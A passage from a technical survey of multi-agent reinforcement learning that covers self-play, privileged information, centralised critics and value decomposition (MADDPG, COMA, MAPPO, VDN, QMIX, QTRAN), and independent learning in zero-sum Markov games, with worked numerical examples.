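In Go, both players see the whole board and every move, so a log of actions gives a learner no information it wouldn't have in a real match. The simulator instead gives the designer control over the games and lets them generate many more. In self-play, the current program plays both colours, and the computer stores each position with the move and the final result. The program learns to favour moves that led to wins, and the updated program then plays both colours again. A game of 200 moves yields 100 positions from each side.

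The rules of Go are also a perfect generative model. A given move in a given position always has the same result, so one call is enough to determine each entry. The bounds above still have no practical use, because they grow with the number of states and Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions. Go programs rely on neural networks to generalise from one position to similar ones.

StarCraft adds hidden information. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, while the game software holds the whole map. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) cites the 2019 StarCraft system among those that gave a critic hidden game state during training.

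Cooperative tasks use more of what the simulator provides. Suppose ten warehouse robots can each move in four directions or wait, and all receive the same reward for deliveries. Two of them meet head-on in a narrow aisle and block it. A robot learning independently observes only that entering this aisle sometimes leads to a low reward. The simulator's log records that both robots entered from opposite ends in the same second. The designer can restart from just before the jam as often as necessary, or replay the moment with one of the two, robot 3, waiting and everything else unchanged. Averaged over enough replays, the difference in deliveries measures the effect of robot 3 entering instead of waiting.

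If each estimate took 1,000 calls, filling in the joint table for this one state and step would take 9.8 billion calls, or nearly three hours at a million calls a second. A thousand rounds of Q-FTRL would take 50,000 calls, a twentieth of a second. (The constants in both bounds are unknown, so the 1,000 is only for illustration.)

Q-FTRL is faster but has a weaker guarantee. It finds a CCE, which may be a poor one for a team. The climbing game has an equilibrium worth 7 although another joint action earns 11, and Q-FTRL's guarantee allows either. A central planner with an accurate joint table would pick the 11. But if only one of the 9,765,625 joint actions is good and there is no information about which one, any method has to try a large share of them to find it. Q-FTRL's bound can contain a sum because the algorithm doesn't have to find the best outcome for the team.

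Because one company owns all the robots, it still controls their policies once they start work, but it no longer has the simulator's perfect view of the warehouse.

### Training on information the agents will not have

Robotics researchers call such a view privileged information. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists exact velocities, contact forces, object positions and terrain shape as information that a simulator often exposes but a physical robot cannot measure directly. During training, this information is commonly given either to a critic, which the robot does not need afterwards, or to a teacher policy, which a student policy then learns to imitate from ordinary observations.

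Imitation can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a robot is at a blind corner where the way is clear 90 per cent of the time. Going gives a reward of 1 if the way is clear and −100 if it is not, because the robot collides. Stopping always gives 0. A teacher that can see round the corner goes only when the way is clear. A student that cannot see round it, trained to match the teacher's choices, learns to go 90 per cent of the time and averages −8.19, which is worse than always stopping. The teacher always knew whether the way was clear, so its behaviour doesn't show the student how to act when unsure.

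In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that this failure can occur even when observations carry useful information about the state. They also found that imitation works when an agent's history of observations and actions always determines the current state. The designer can then train the teacher with any standard method and separately learn to infer the state from the history. The data and computing time needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without privileged information, the data needed for some problems of this kind grow exponentially with the number of past steps required to identify the state.

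In small, randomly generated problems that met the condition, imitation had the highest average reward in all eight settings. Its lead over the next-best method was usually within the reported spread, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem.

With several agents, the condition is stricter because each agent must be able to work out the state from its own information. If the agents can do so only by pooling what they know, computing even a CCE is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist. Privileged information cannot remove this difficulty, because the problem is this hard even for someone who knows the game completely. Learning to work out the state also takes more care than in the single-agent case. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by departing from its policy alone, and such a departure can lead to states that the teachers' own play rarely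 visits. The algorithm of Cai and colleagues therefore lets one agent at a time explore while the others keep to the teachers' policies.

If the history does not determine the state, the simulator can still help an agent learn a belief, meaning how likely each state is given recent observations. With a belief-weighted critic, the data needed again stays polynomial for a large class of problems, although computing time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. The critic does not need the complete state, which is often unavailable. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) show in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy gradient.

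### Where nobody controls all the agents

In many deployed systems, the other agents belong to someone else. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives wireless allocation, security, online advertising auctions and driving as examples in which each agent's results depend on how others respond. Transmitters from different operators choose at the same time without knowing each other's choices. A security force can only partly observe the people it is trying to stop. A car can detect the position of the car ahead but has no access to the other manufacturer's driving policy, which may change with the next software update.

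A learner in these settings can still aim for low regret. Liu, Luo and colleagues prove a regret bound that holds against any opponent and grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. But the learner has no joint actions to fill in a table with.

A central learner can be technically possible but unwelcome. In a local energy market, households with solar panels and batteries trade electricity with their neighbours. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026) note in *MARLEM* that a central controller would need each household's consumption data or authority over its equipment, which raises privacy and security concerns and creates a single point of failure. They object to centralised training for the same reasons, even if the households act alone afterwards.

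MARLEM is a simulator, so its designer could log everything, but its agents learn separately because they would have to in a real market. To help them coordinate, the designer adds system-wide measures, such as grid congestion and the balance of supply and demand, to their observations and rewards. No agent has to reveal its individual actions. But in a real market, someone would have to compute and publish these measures, and a household would care about them only if they affected its bill.

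### Replacing the missing actions

**Communication.** In the 2018 paper, each networked agent estimates the value of joint actions for the whole team and repeatedly averages its estimate's parameters with its neighbours'. This spreads information about rewards but not about actions, which the method assumes every agent can see. If actions were hidden, agents would have to send those too. A transmitter with two power levels would need to send only one bit per slot. The messages would have to arrive reliably, and the senders would have to be honest, which teammates have reason to be but a jammer does not.

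Averaging also has to happen often enough. Chen and colleagues studied a simpler problem, in which agents learn Q-values in separate copies of one single-agent environment and periodically average them. With fewer than roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ averaging rounds, there are environments in which extra agents don't improve accuracy. At $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is around 100 rounds, ignoring logarithms. This calculation doesn't account for how agents that share one game affect each other's results.

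A could try to infer B's action from what happened next. In the two-state band, when A uses high power, congestion follows with probability 0.9 if B also uses high power and 0.3 if B uses low power. If B is equally likely to do either, the probability that B used high power in a congested slot is 0.75. If A guesses "high" after congestion and "low" otherwise, it is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

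The calculation uses the transition table, which A cannot learn without seeing B's actions. If A fills in the table from its own guesses about those actions, it labels every congested slot "B high". It then concludes that congestion always follows B's high power and never follows B's low power, when the true rates are 90 and 30 per cent. To infer B's actions, A needs independent evidence, such as an antenna that picks up B's signal directly or a table from a simulator with accurate physics.

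**Simulated opponents.** The designer can write or train policies for the other agents and recover every row of the first table. The learner then sees all the actions, but the other agents' actions come from invented policies. Suppose the simulated B uses high power 20 per cent of the time. A learns to use high power, which earns 4.0 per slot on average. If the real B uses high power 80 per cent of the time, A earns only 1.0, when low power would have earned 1.6. More training against the simulated B would only strengthen A's preference for high power.

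An error in the model of B's policy does not always matter this much. In the radio game, high power is A's better choice whenever B uses high power less than half the time. If B actually uses it 45 per cent of the time, A still chooses correctly, although it earns 2.75 instead of the expected 4.0. A designer therefore needs to know whether plausible errors in the opponent model would change the best response.

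Experiments on small games show how large the loss can be. Wei and Luke's lenient learner succeeded in 9,999 of 10,000 runs of the climbing game when paired with a copy of itself, but in only 27 when paired with a plain Q-learner. Littman's soccer Q-learner, trained against a copy of itself, never won against a challenger trained to beat it.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the designer can avoid guessing how the opponent will play, because a minimax policy computed from an accurate joint table secures at least the value of the game against any opponent. Only the simulator's physics and rewards have to be right. However, such a policy may win less against a weak opponent than one trained to exploit that opponent. This guarantee does not extend to general-sum games, where an agent's payoff at an equilibrium depends on the others also playing their equilibrium strategies.

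## Centralised training for agents that act alone

A warehouse robot at work cannot see what the other nine are about to do, so a table of joint values is of little use to it. The owner can still log every robot's actions in a simulator and use the log to train ten policies that each run on one robot's own sensors. This is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). At work, the probability of a joint action is a product of separate choices:

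$$\pi(a\mid\tau)=\prod_i\pi^i(a^i\mid\tau^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is agent $i$'s history, everything it has observed and done so far, and $\tau$ is the list of all agents' histories. Training can use the joint action, the hidden state and all of $\tau$, as long as agent $i$'s policy needs only $\tau^i$ to run.

Q-learning does not fit this split naturally, as Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, point out. The Q-function chooses the actions, so whatever goes into it during training has to be available at execution too. Actor-critic methods avoid the problem by keeping the policy (the actor) separate from the value estimate (the critic), which the designer throws away after training. Value-decomposition methods instead build the team's value out of one piece per agent, and each agent keeps its own piece. Five well-known methods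 use the information like this:

| Method | What the training-time estimator takes in | Others' actions? | What each agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | All observations and actions, in a separate critic per agent | Yes | A policy on its own observations |
| COMA | The state and the joint action, in one critic | Yes | A policy on its own history |
| MAPPO | The state or all observations, in one critic | No | A policy on its own observations |
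| VDN | Each agent's history and action, added into a team value | Yes, through the sum | Its own value function |
| QMIX | As VDN, but combined with weights that depend on the state | Yes, through the mixing | Its own value function |

### A critic for every agent

Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. Agent $i$'s critic $Q^i(x,a^1,\dots,a^N)$ takes in $x$, which contains all the agents' observations and any extra state information, along with everybody's actions. In its simplest form, the policy update is

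$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid o^i)\;Q^i(x,a^1,\dots,a^N)\right]$$

This is REINFORCE with the critic's estimate in place of the episode's total reward. The policy takes only the agent's own observation, $o^i$, as input. The original MADDPG is for continuous actions such as steering angles. Its policies output a single action, and training changes that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Each critic learns from its own agent's reward, so the method works for opponents as well as teammates.

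The main argument for including everyone's actions is that they make the environment stationary. For any two joint policies $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$,

$$P(s'\mid s,a,\pi)=P(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,a,\tilde\pi)$$

Seeing every agent's actions lets a learner reuse old experience. Suppose the log of the radio band shows that A used low power, B used high power and the band became congested. That record is still a fair sample of how the band responds to those actions, however much B's policy has changed since.

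However, the equation covers only the next state, and the critic estimates long-run value. Its new estimate after each step is

$$r^i+\gamma\,Q^i(x',\tilde a^1,\dots,\tilde a^N)$$

where each $\tilde a^j$ is what agent $j$'s current policy would do next. When B's policy changes, this number changes too. MADDPG can recompute it from old records, but only because the designer has B's current policy to hand. Lowe and colleagues think this is a mild requirement in simulation. They also describe a version in which each agent learns a model of the others' policies, but that still requires the others' observations and actions.

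The critic can also overestimate the value of actions, which can harm training. The policy moves towards actions that the critic overvalues, and the critic then uses those actions in its next estimate. Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, found that MADDPG's critic tended to overestimate values on a navigation task, especially early in training, and that runs in which this happened ended much worse. They train two critics per agent and use the lower estimate. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although many later methods adopted its centralised critic.

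### Credit for one agent's action

If ten robots share one reward, all ten get the same feedback, including the one that blocked the aisle. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, designed COMA to separate their contributions. COMA has one critic $Q(s,a)$ for the whole team. For each agent, it subtracts a counterfactual baseline, which is the value the team could expect if that agent chose again from its own policy while everybody else did the same as before:

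$$A^i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{\tilde a^i}\pi^i(\tilde a^i\mid\tau^i)\,Q\big(s,(\tilde a^i,a^{-i})\big)$$

In the climbing game, $(a_0,b_0)$ earns 11 but a mismatch can earn −30. Suppose both agents choose at random and play $(a_2,b_1)$, which earns 6. With $b_1$ fixed, A's three actions would have earned −30, 7 and 6, an average of −5.67, so A's credit is 6 − (−5.67) = 11.67. With $a_2$ fixed, B's three actions would have earned 0, 6 and 5, an average of 3.67, so B's credit is 6 − 3.67 = 2.33. A gets more credit because one of its alternatives would have earned −30.

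The idea comes from difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken some default action, such as robot 3 waiting in the warehouse jam. Each comparison normally takes an extra simulation, and someone has to choose the default. COMA gets its comparison from the critic instead. To keep the network small, Foerster and colleagues feed it the other agents' actions and have it output one value for each action the remaining agent could take. For ten robots with five actions each, the network needs five outputs instead of one for every joint action.

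Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) argue in *QMIX* that COMA can be wasteful because it needs fresh data from the current policies, and that its fully centralised critic becomes impractical to train with more than a handful of agents.

MAPPO, described by Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, applies PPO to each agent and gives the critic global information. The critic estimates $V(s)$, the value of the situation, without taking actions as input, which is why some researchers class MAPPO as an independent method. In the climbing game, $V$ is the average of all nine payoffs, −3.44, and both agents get a credit of 9.44. MAPPO therefore does not separate A's contribution from B's.

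Global information varies by task. When the environment provides no global state, Yu and colleagues concatenate all the agents' observations. For StarCraft, they also add details specific to each agent. In their football tasks, every agent already observes the full state, so MAPPO and its independent version, IPPO, are the same algorithm there.

### Why a better-informed critic need not help

COMA's critic can learn that $(a_0,b_0)$ is worth 11, but A's policy still moves towards $a_2$ because A's credit, averaged over B's random choices, is −2.89 for $a_0$, −4.22 for $a_1$ and 7.11 for $a_2$. MAPPO's credits have the same averages, and so do those of an independent learner that subtracts its own average reward from each reward.

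Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is no accident. An independent critic, once it has converged, is the average of the centralised one over whatever the agent cannot see:

$$Q^i(\tau^i,a^i)=\mathbb{E}\left[Q(\tau,a)\mid\tau^i,a^i\right]$$

The policy update also averages over B's history and action, because A's policy cannot depend on them. The two critics therefore give the same expected gradient. In 50 runs of the climbing game per method, policies trained with either critic settled on $(a_2,b_2)$, worth 5, while a controller that chose both actions always found the joint action worth 11.

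The individual updates do differ, and the centralised critic's are noisier. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a breakfast game in which one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other pairs earn nothing. If both agents choose at random, a converged independent critic always gives cereal a value of 1.5, while a centralised critic gives it 3 with milk and 0 with vodka. COMA's baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. The credit for cereal is then 1.5 with milk and −0.5 with vodka, whereas an independent learner with its own baseline would get a steady 0.5.

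This seems to contradict Lowe and colleagues, who argued that ignoring others' actions makes policy gradients noisier. In their example, $N$ agents each pick one of two actions at random and are rewarded for matching, and the probability that a single-sample gradient estimate points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$. As printed, the example rewards a match on either action, which makes the true gradient zero, but the argument works if only one of the two matches is rewarded. With ten agents, about one episode in a thousand then gets a reward. That is a problem for methods that learn from raw rewards, but a joint critic has it too, since its value is also zero for every other joint action. A converged independent critic averages the rare reward over all the occasions when the agent chose correctly, so each of them moves the policy slightly in the right direction.

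That result assumes the critics have converged. Before then, the independent critic has to learn the average, 1.5, from 3s and 0s, and it has to adjust whenever the partner's habits change, while the centralised critic's values of 3 and 0 stay correct. Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between a biased critic and noisy policy updates, and expect neither kind of critic to be better in every task. More agents or more varied observations add to the noise. In a task where agents must catch a target together, the centralised critic fell behind when they enlarged the grid from 4×4 to 12×12.

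### The error of looking only at the state

Many centralised critics take in the true state, which is compact and accurate, and leave out the agents' histories. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can bias the policy gradient when agents see only part of the state.

In their example, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one. If both agents listen, the team's reward is −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. If each agent listens twice and then opens the door it thinks is safer, choosing at random if it heard one sound from each side, the expected reward for opening is −12.175. Adding −4 for the two rounds of listening gives the plan an expected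 total of −16.175.

A critic given only the tiger's position puts the value of listening at −18.175. The tiger does not move, so this critic cannot distinguish the first step from the third. Since the agents listen in two steps out of three, its estimate assumes they listen with probability two-thirds at every step. This gives an average of three rounds of listening instead of two, which adds 2 to the total penalty for listening.

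The error is much larger once the agents have gathered some information. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door earns 19.93 on average. The state-only value of listening is still −18.175, because the state doesn't include what the agents have heard. Training with such a critic therefore doesn't reward the policy for gathering information before acting.

Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that uses both the histories and the state. Its values, averaged over the states that are possible given the histories, equal the correct history-based values, so the gradient is right on average. In theory its updates are the noisiest of all, but it did well in their experiments because it is easier to learn. They count versions of COMA and MADDPG among the methods with state-only critics, and MAPPO among those that use both. They also found that agents in many popular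 benchmarks observe too much for the error from state-only critics to show. The error does not arise in a fully observed Markov game, where policies depend only on the current state.

### Team values that come apart

With a centralised critic, knowledge of the best joint action stays in the critic. Value decomposition puts it into the values that the agents act on. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest version, VDN, for teams with one shared reward:

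$$Q_{tot}(\tau,a)=\sum_iQ^i(\tau^i,a^i)$$

During training, the learner adds up the values of the agents' chosen actions and adjusts them so that the sum, $Q_{tot}$, moves towards the team's reward plus the discounted value of the next step. This update needs every agent's action, but the learner never builds a joint table. At execution, each agent picks the action with its own highest value. Because the sum is largest when every term is largest, these separate choices also maximise $Q_{tot}$.

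Rashid and colleagues saw that a plain sum is stricter than necessary. The separate choices still maximise the team value if raising any agent's value never lowers it:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q^i}\ge0\qquad\text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX combines the agents' values in a mixing network with non-negative weights, so the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute those weights from the state. Feeding the state directly into the mixing network would force the team's value to move in only one direction as each state variable increased. Because each agent can choose its own best action, finding the best joint action for ten robots with five actions each takes 50 comparisons instead of 9,765,625. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the mixing network could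 sit in a central manager that receives only each agent's action values and sends back corrections, so training needs little communication.

A two-step game shows what the extra flexibility is worth. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe game, in which every joint action earns 7, and a risky one:

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 8 |

No sum of separate agent values can match the payoffs in the risky game. The closest sum gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5 for the four cells, and Rashid and colleagues' trained VDN estimated the best cell at 6.51. Since this is less than the safe game's reward of 7, the VDN agents chose the safe game. QMIX learned all four values correctly, and its agents received a reward of 8.

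QMIX fails when an agent's best action depends on what another agent does in the same step. *QR-MIX* (2020) gives this example:

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| $a_1$ | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If QMIX gives $a_0$ at least as high a value as $a_1$, the team value of $a_0$ must be at least that of $a_1$ whatever B does, but against $b_1$, $a_0$ earns −12 and $a_1$ earns 0. If QMIX gives $a_1$ the higher value, the team value of $a_1$ must be at least that of $a_0$ whatever B does, but against $b_0$, $a_0$ earns 12 and $a_1$ earns −12. QMIX must therefore get at least one payoff in the table wrong.

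Whether the agents act correctly depends on which cells QMIX gets wrong. If all nine joint actions come up equally often and QMIX ranks $a_0$ and $b_0$ first, its closest fit is 12 in the top-left cell and −6 everywhere else, and the agents would act correctly. If it ranks them last, the closest fit is −7.2 in the five cells that involve $a_0$ or $b_0$ and 0 in the other four, and the agents would choose a joint action worth 0. The first fit has the smaller squared error, 288 against 461, but training may not find it. In *QR-MIX*, the learner fitted the four zeros but not the 12. VDN's closest fit ranks all actions equally, because every row and every column averages −4.

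The failure comes from QMIX's constraint, since separate agents could play this game if A valued $a_0$ most and B valued $b_0$ most. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls a task factorisable if there are separate values whose individual maxima give the best joint action, and it introduces a method designed to handle any such task. The method learns an unrestricted joint value alongside the separate ones. When agents observe everything, the separate values must add up to the joint value at the best joint action and to at least the joint value everywhere else. In the table above, values of 6 for $a_0$ and $b_0$ and 0 for the other actions meet these conditions. The sums are far too high in the −12 cells, but the largest sum is still at the best joint action. In *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), both QTRAN and a method without the monotonic constraint recovered the payoffs of two small games,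 while QMIX and a related method, QPLEX, did not.

### Failures at execution

No training procedure can give agents information that they lack when they act. *QTRAN++* (2020) describes a one-step game with two equally likely hidden states. Both agents should choose A in one state and B in the other, but neither can see which state it is in. The best they can do is always play the pair of actions with the higher average payoff. QMIX sometimes failed to learn this policy. Because its mixing weights depend on the hidden state, it could set them close to zero in one state and fit only the other state's payoffs. The agents' own values then reflected only that state, and which state it was depended on the network's initialisation.

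Agents also depend on their partners. In the penalty game, an agent can learn to play for either of the two corners worth 10, but it does well only if its partner plays for the same one. To make agents less dependent on particular partners or opponents, Lowe and colleagues train several policies for each agent and pick one at random for each episode.

Agents can learn some coordination in advance. Hedman (2026), in *MD-BED*, applies CTDE to teams that choose scientific experiments, such as separate laboratories studying the same question. At execution, each laboratory sees only its own results. If each one trains to maximise the information it gathers itself, two may run the same experiment. Hedman measures this overlap by subtracting the information in the pooled results from the sum of what each laboratory learned. If two laboratories settle the same yes-or-no question, each learns one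 bit but together they learn only one, so the gap is one bit. Training on the pooled information reduced the gap, and the laboratories specialised without communicating. But a laboratory still cannot change its plans in response to what another has just found.

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared the costs of decentralised and centrally planned maintenance in four-component systems. Each agent decides when to inspect and repair one component. The systems are small enough for a central planner to find near-optimal policies. Decentralised policies cost on average 0.3 per cent more than the planner's when the system needs all four components, and 10.3 per cent more when it needs only one. In the second case, the best method cost 6.3 per cent more.

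Spare components make coordination harder because the team needs only one repair, but one of the agents has to make it. Suppose two agents each look after a pump, a repair carries a penalty of 1, and the team loses 10 if neither pump works.

| | B repairs | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A repairs** | −2 | −1 |
| **A waits** | −1 | −10 |

A should repair only if B does not, so QMIX cannot represent this table. VDN's closest fit gives repairing an average of −1.5 and waiting −5.5, so both agents repair and the team pays 2 instead of 1. Bhustali and colleagues also conclude, from their own simplified repair game, that methods that split the team's value can be suboptimal when components are redundant. However, some of their 10.3 per cent gap may be out of reach for any agents that act on their own information, however well they learn, because the planner has every component's inspection results.

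## Learning from one's own rewards in zero-sum and common-interest games

Centralised critics and value decomposition both need a log of every agent's actions during training. Without that log, each agent must learn from the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and a designer can do little more than give all the agents a good learning rule. Agents using simple rules can cycle around an equilibrium forever in a two-player zero-sum game, while in a common-reward game they usually converge, though sometimes to a poor outcome.

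### Going round in circles

In matching pennies, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If A shows heads with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, A's average payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ and B's is the negative of that. Suppose each player follows the gradient of its own payoff:

$$p\leftarrow p+\eta\,(4q-2),\qquad q\leftarrow q-\eta\,(4p-2)$$

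Neither player needs to see the other's coin, because $4q-2$ is just the difference between A's average payoffs from heads and from tails. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $p=0.7$, $q=0.5$, the first six steps are:

| Step | $p$ | $q$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.420 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.668 | 0.340 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.604 | 0.273 | 0.250 |
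| 4 | 0.513 | 0.231 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 0.226 | 0.290 |
| 6 | 0.296 | 0.264 | 0.312 |

When A shows too many heads, B moves towards tails. Heads then loses money for A, so A also moves towards tails, and B moves back towards heads. The players' distance from the equilibrium grows by 7.7 per cent at every step until one player's probability of heads reaches 0 or 1. A smaller $\eta$ slows this outward spiral but never reverses it.

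In a one-state game like this, the average of all the policies played comes close to the equilibrium if the steps are small. Daskalakis and colleagues warn that averaging may fail in Markov games, because the argument for it relies on convexity, which those games lack.

Policies can also cycle in games where players have no need to randomise. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Anne Condon on one class of these games, in which only one player chooses in each state and the only rewards come at the end. Even when each player knows the exact value of every action against the opponent's current policy, the policies can cycle if both players run policy iteration, which switches to the action that currently looks best in every state, or if both play a full best response in every episode. But if one player runs policy iteration and the other plays a full best response each time, they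 converge.

### One slow player and one fast one

Daskalakis and colleagues obtained a similar result for players who learn only from samples. Each player runs REINFORCE on its own trajectories and occasionally plays a random action, which keeps the gradient estimates from becoming too noisy. The method differs from the textbook version only in that one player uses a much smaller step size than the other.

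Matching pennies shows why this helps. Suppose B switches to its best reply at every step while A follows its gradient with $\eta=0.01$, starting with probability $p=0.71$ of showing heads. B shows tails, and $p$ falls by 0.02 per step until it passes one half. B then switches to heads, and $p$ rises again. From then on, $p$ alternates between 0.51 and 0.49, where even the best opponent wins only 0.02 per round on average. B's policy remains poor because it keeps jumping between always heads and always tails, and an opponent who knew which was coming could win 1 every round.

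The general guarantee is one-sided for the same reason. Write $V$ for the slow player's expected total reward, $\pi^A_k$ for its policy in episode $k$, and $V^\star$ for the value of the game. Then

$$V^\star-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{\pi^B}V(\pi^A_k,\pi^B)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

This guarantee averages the errors of the slow player's policies, not the policies themselves. If one of the $N$ policies is picked at random and played against the worst possible opponent for that policy, the expected shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee doesn't cover the slow player's last policy on its own, or any of the fast player's policies.

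The proof uses a property called gradient domination. $V$ is not concave in A's policy, but when B's policy is fixed, any policy that A cannot improve with a small change is close to a best response. B learns so much faster that it stays near its best response, so A is in effect doing gradient ascent on its worst-case payoff. The bound also depends on how well the starting states cover the states that best-responding players visit, since plain policy gradient does not search for states that are hard to reach.

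The theorem uses tiny step sizes, proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow player and $\varepsilon^6$ for the fast player. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ these factors are about $3\times10^{-11}$ and $10^{-6}$, and halving $\varepsilon$ divides the slow player's step by about 1,450. The number of episodes grows only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, and Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents. Even so, the theorem is a proof that independent policy gradient can work rather than a recommendation to use these settings.

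The players must also agree beforehand on which of them learns more slowly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this implicit coordination in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. A designer who writes both players' code can make this choice for them, but players with no prior contact have no way to agree on it.

Looking ahead is another remedy for cycling. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from its original position. In the matching-pennies example, with equal step sizes and $\eta=0.1$, this shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by 7 per cent per step. Daskalakis and colleagues found that the method also converged in small random Markov games. They couldn't prove that it always does, because the condition such proofs normally use fails even in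 some one-state games with a random stopping time.

### Equal players

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed the need for roles by putting both speeds inside each player. A player keeps one table with a value for each state and own action, $q(s,a)$, and another with a value for each state, $v(s)$. In each round it does the following:

1. It chooses an action by Boltzmann exploration over the $q$ values of the current state, at a temperature that falls as it visits the state more often.
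2. It moves $q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus $\gamma v(s')$, with a step size $\alpha$ divided by the probability of the action it took. An action with a probability of 10 per cent gets steps ten times as large, so all the entries for a state change at the same average speed.
3. It moves $v(s)$ towards the average of its $q$ values under its current policy, with a smaller step size $\beta$.

Because $v$ changes slowly, each state's stage game stays nearly fixed while the players learn to play it. The slow updates of $v$ then approximate Shapley's value iteration. Both players run the same code, and neither needs to know that the game is zero-sum or even that there is an opponent.

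If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, and every state keeps coming up whatever the players do, the value estimates converge with probability 1 to the value of the game, and a weighted average of each player's past strategies converges to an equilibrium. If the temperature stops at a positive floor, both end up only near these limits. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) points out that the policies the players actually use may still cycle.

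Cai and colleagues therefore aimed for last-iterate convergence, in which the current policies themselves approach an equilibrium. They add a bonus to each player's payoff for randomising, which damps the spiral. In a simplified version for matching pennies, each player also moves 10 per cent of the way back towards a probability of one half at every step. The distance from the equilibrium then shrinks by 1.5 per cent per step instead of growing by 7.7 per cent.

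In matching pennies the pull is harmless because it leads to the equilibrium. In a game whose equilibrium is elsewhere, such as the jamming game in which A should use channel 1 a quarter of the time, the pull makes the players settle away from the equilibrium. It therefore has to fade, but slowly enough that the cycling doesn't return. In the one-state version of the algorithm, it fades as $t^{-1/8}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. The error bound shrinks at the same rate, with the error measured by the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response.

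For Markov games in which the players keep revisiting every state, the bound is $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any $\nu>0$. Without that condition, Cai and colleagues prove only "path convergence" at a rate of $t^{-1/10}$. This measures the average error in the states the players visit, assuming both play optimally afterwards.

Chen and colleagues gave a finite-time analysis of learning with smoothed best responses. Their method resembles that of Sayin and colleagues but works in two loops. The players hold their value estimates fixed while they learn the stage games, then update the values and start again. The 2023 version of the paper bounds the number of samples by $1/\varepsilon^2$, but only "up to a smoothing bias". The bias arises because Boltzmann exploration leads the players to an equilibrium of a game that rewards randomising, not of the original game.

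Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but almost stops exploration. With two actions whose estimated payoffs are 1 and −1, a player picks the worse one 12 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but only about twice in a billion rounds at temperature 0.1. If the estimate is wrong, the player will hardly ever find out. The revised version, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives this as the reason the earlier bounds for a true Nash equilibrium grew exponentially with $1/\varepsilon$. With a fixed amount of extra random play, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$.

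### What hidden actions cost

The best rate so far comes from Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. The algorithm divides play into "covers", each of which ends once the players have visited every state. During a cover, a player adjusts its policy after every round, and a fast-moving average tracks the value of the current play in each state. The player moves its working value estimates towards that average only at the end of the cover, and by a capped amount. It also lowers its bonus for randomising, but does so more slowly if the value estimates are lagging behind.

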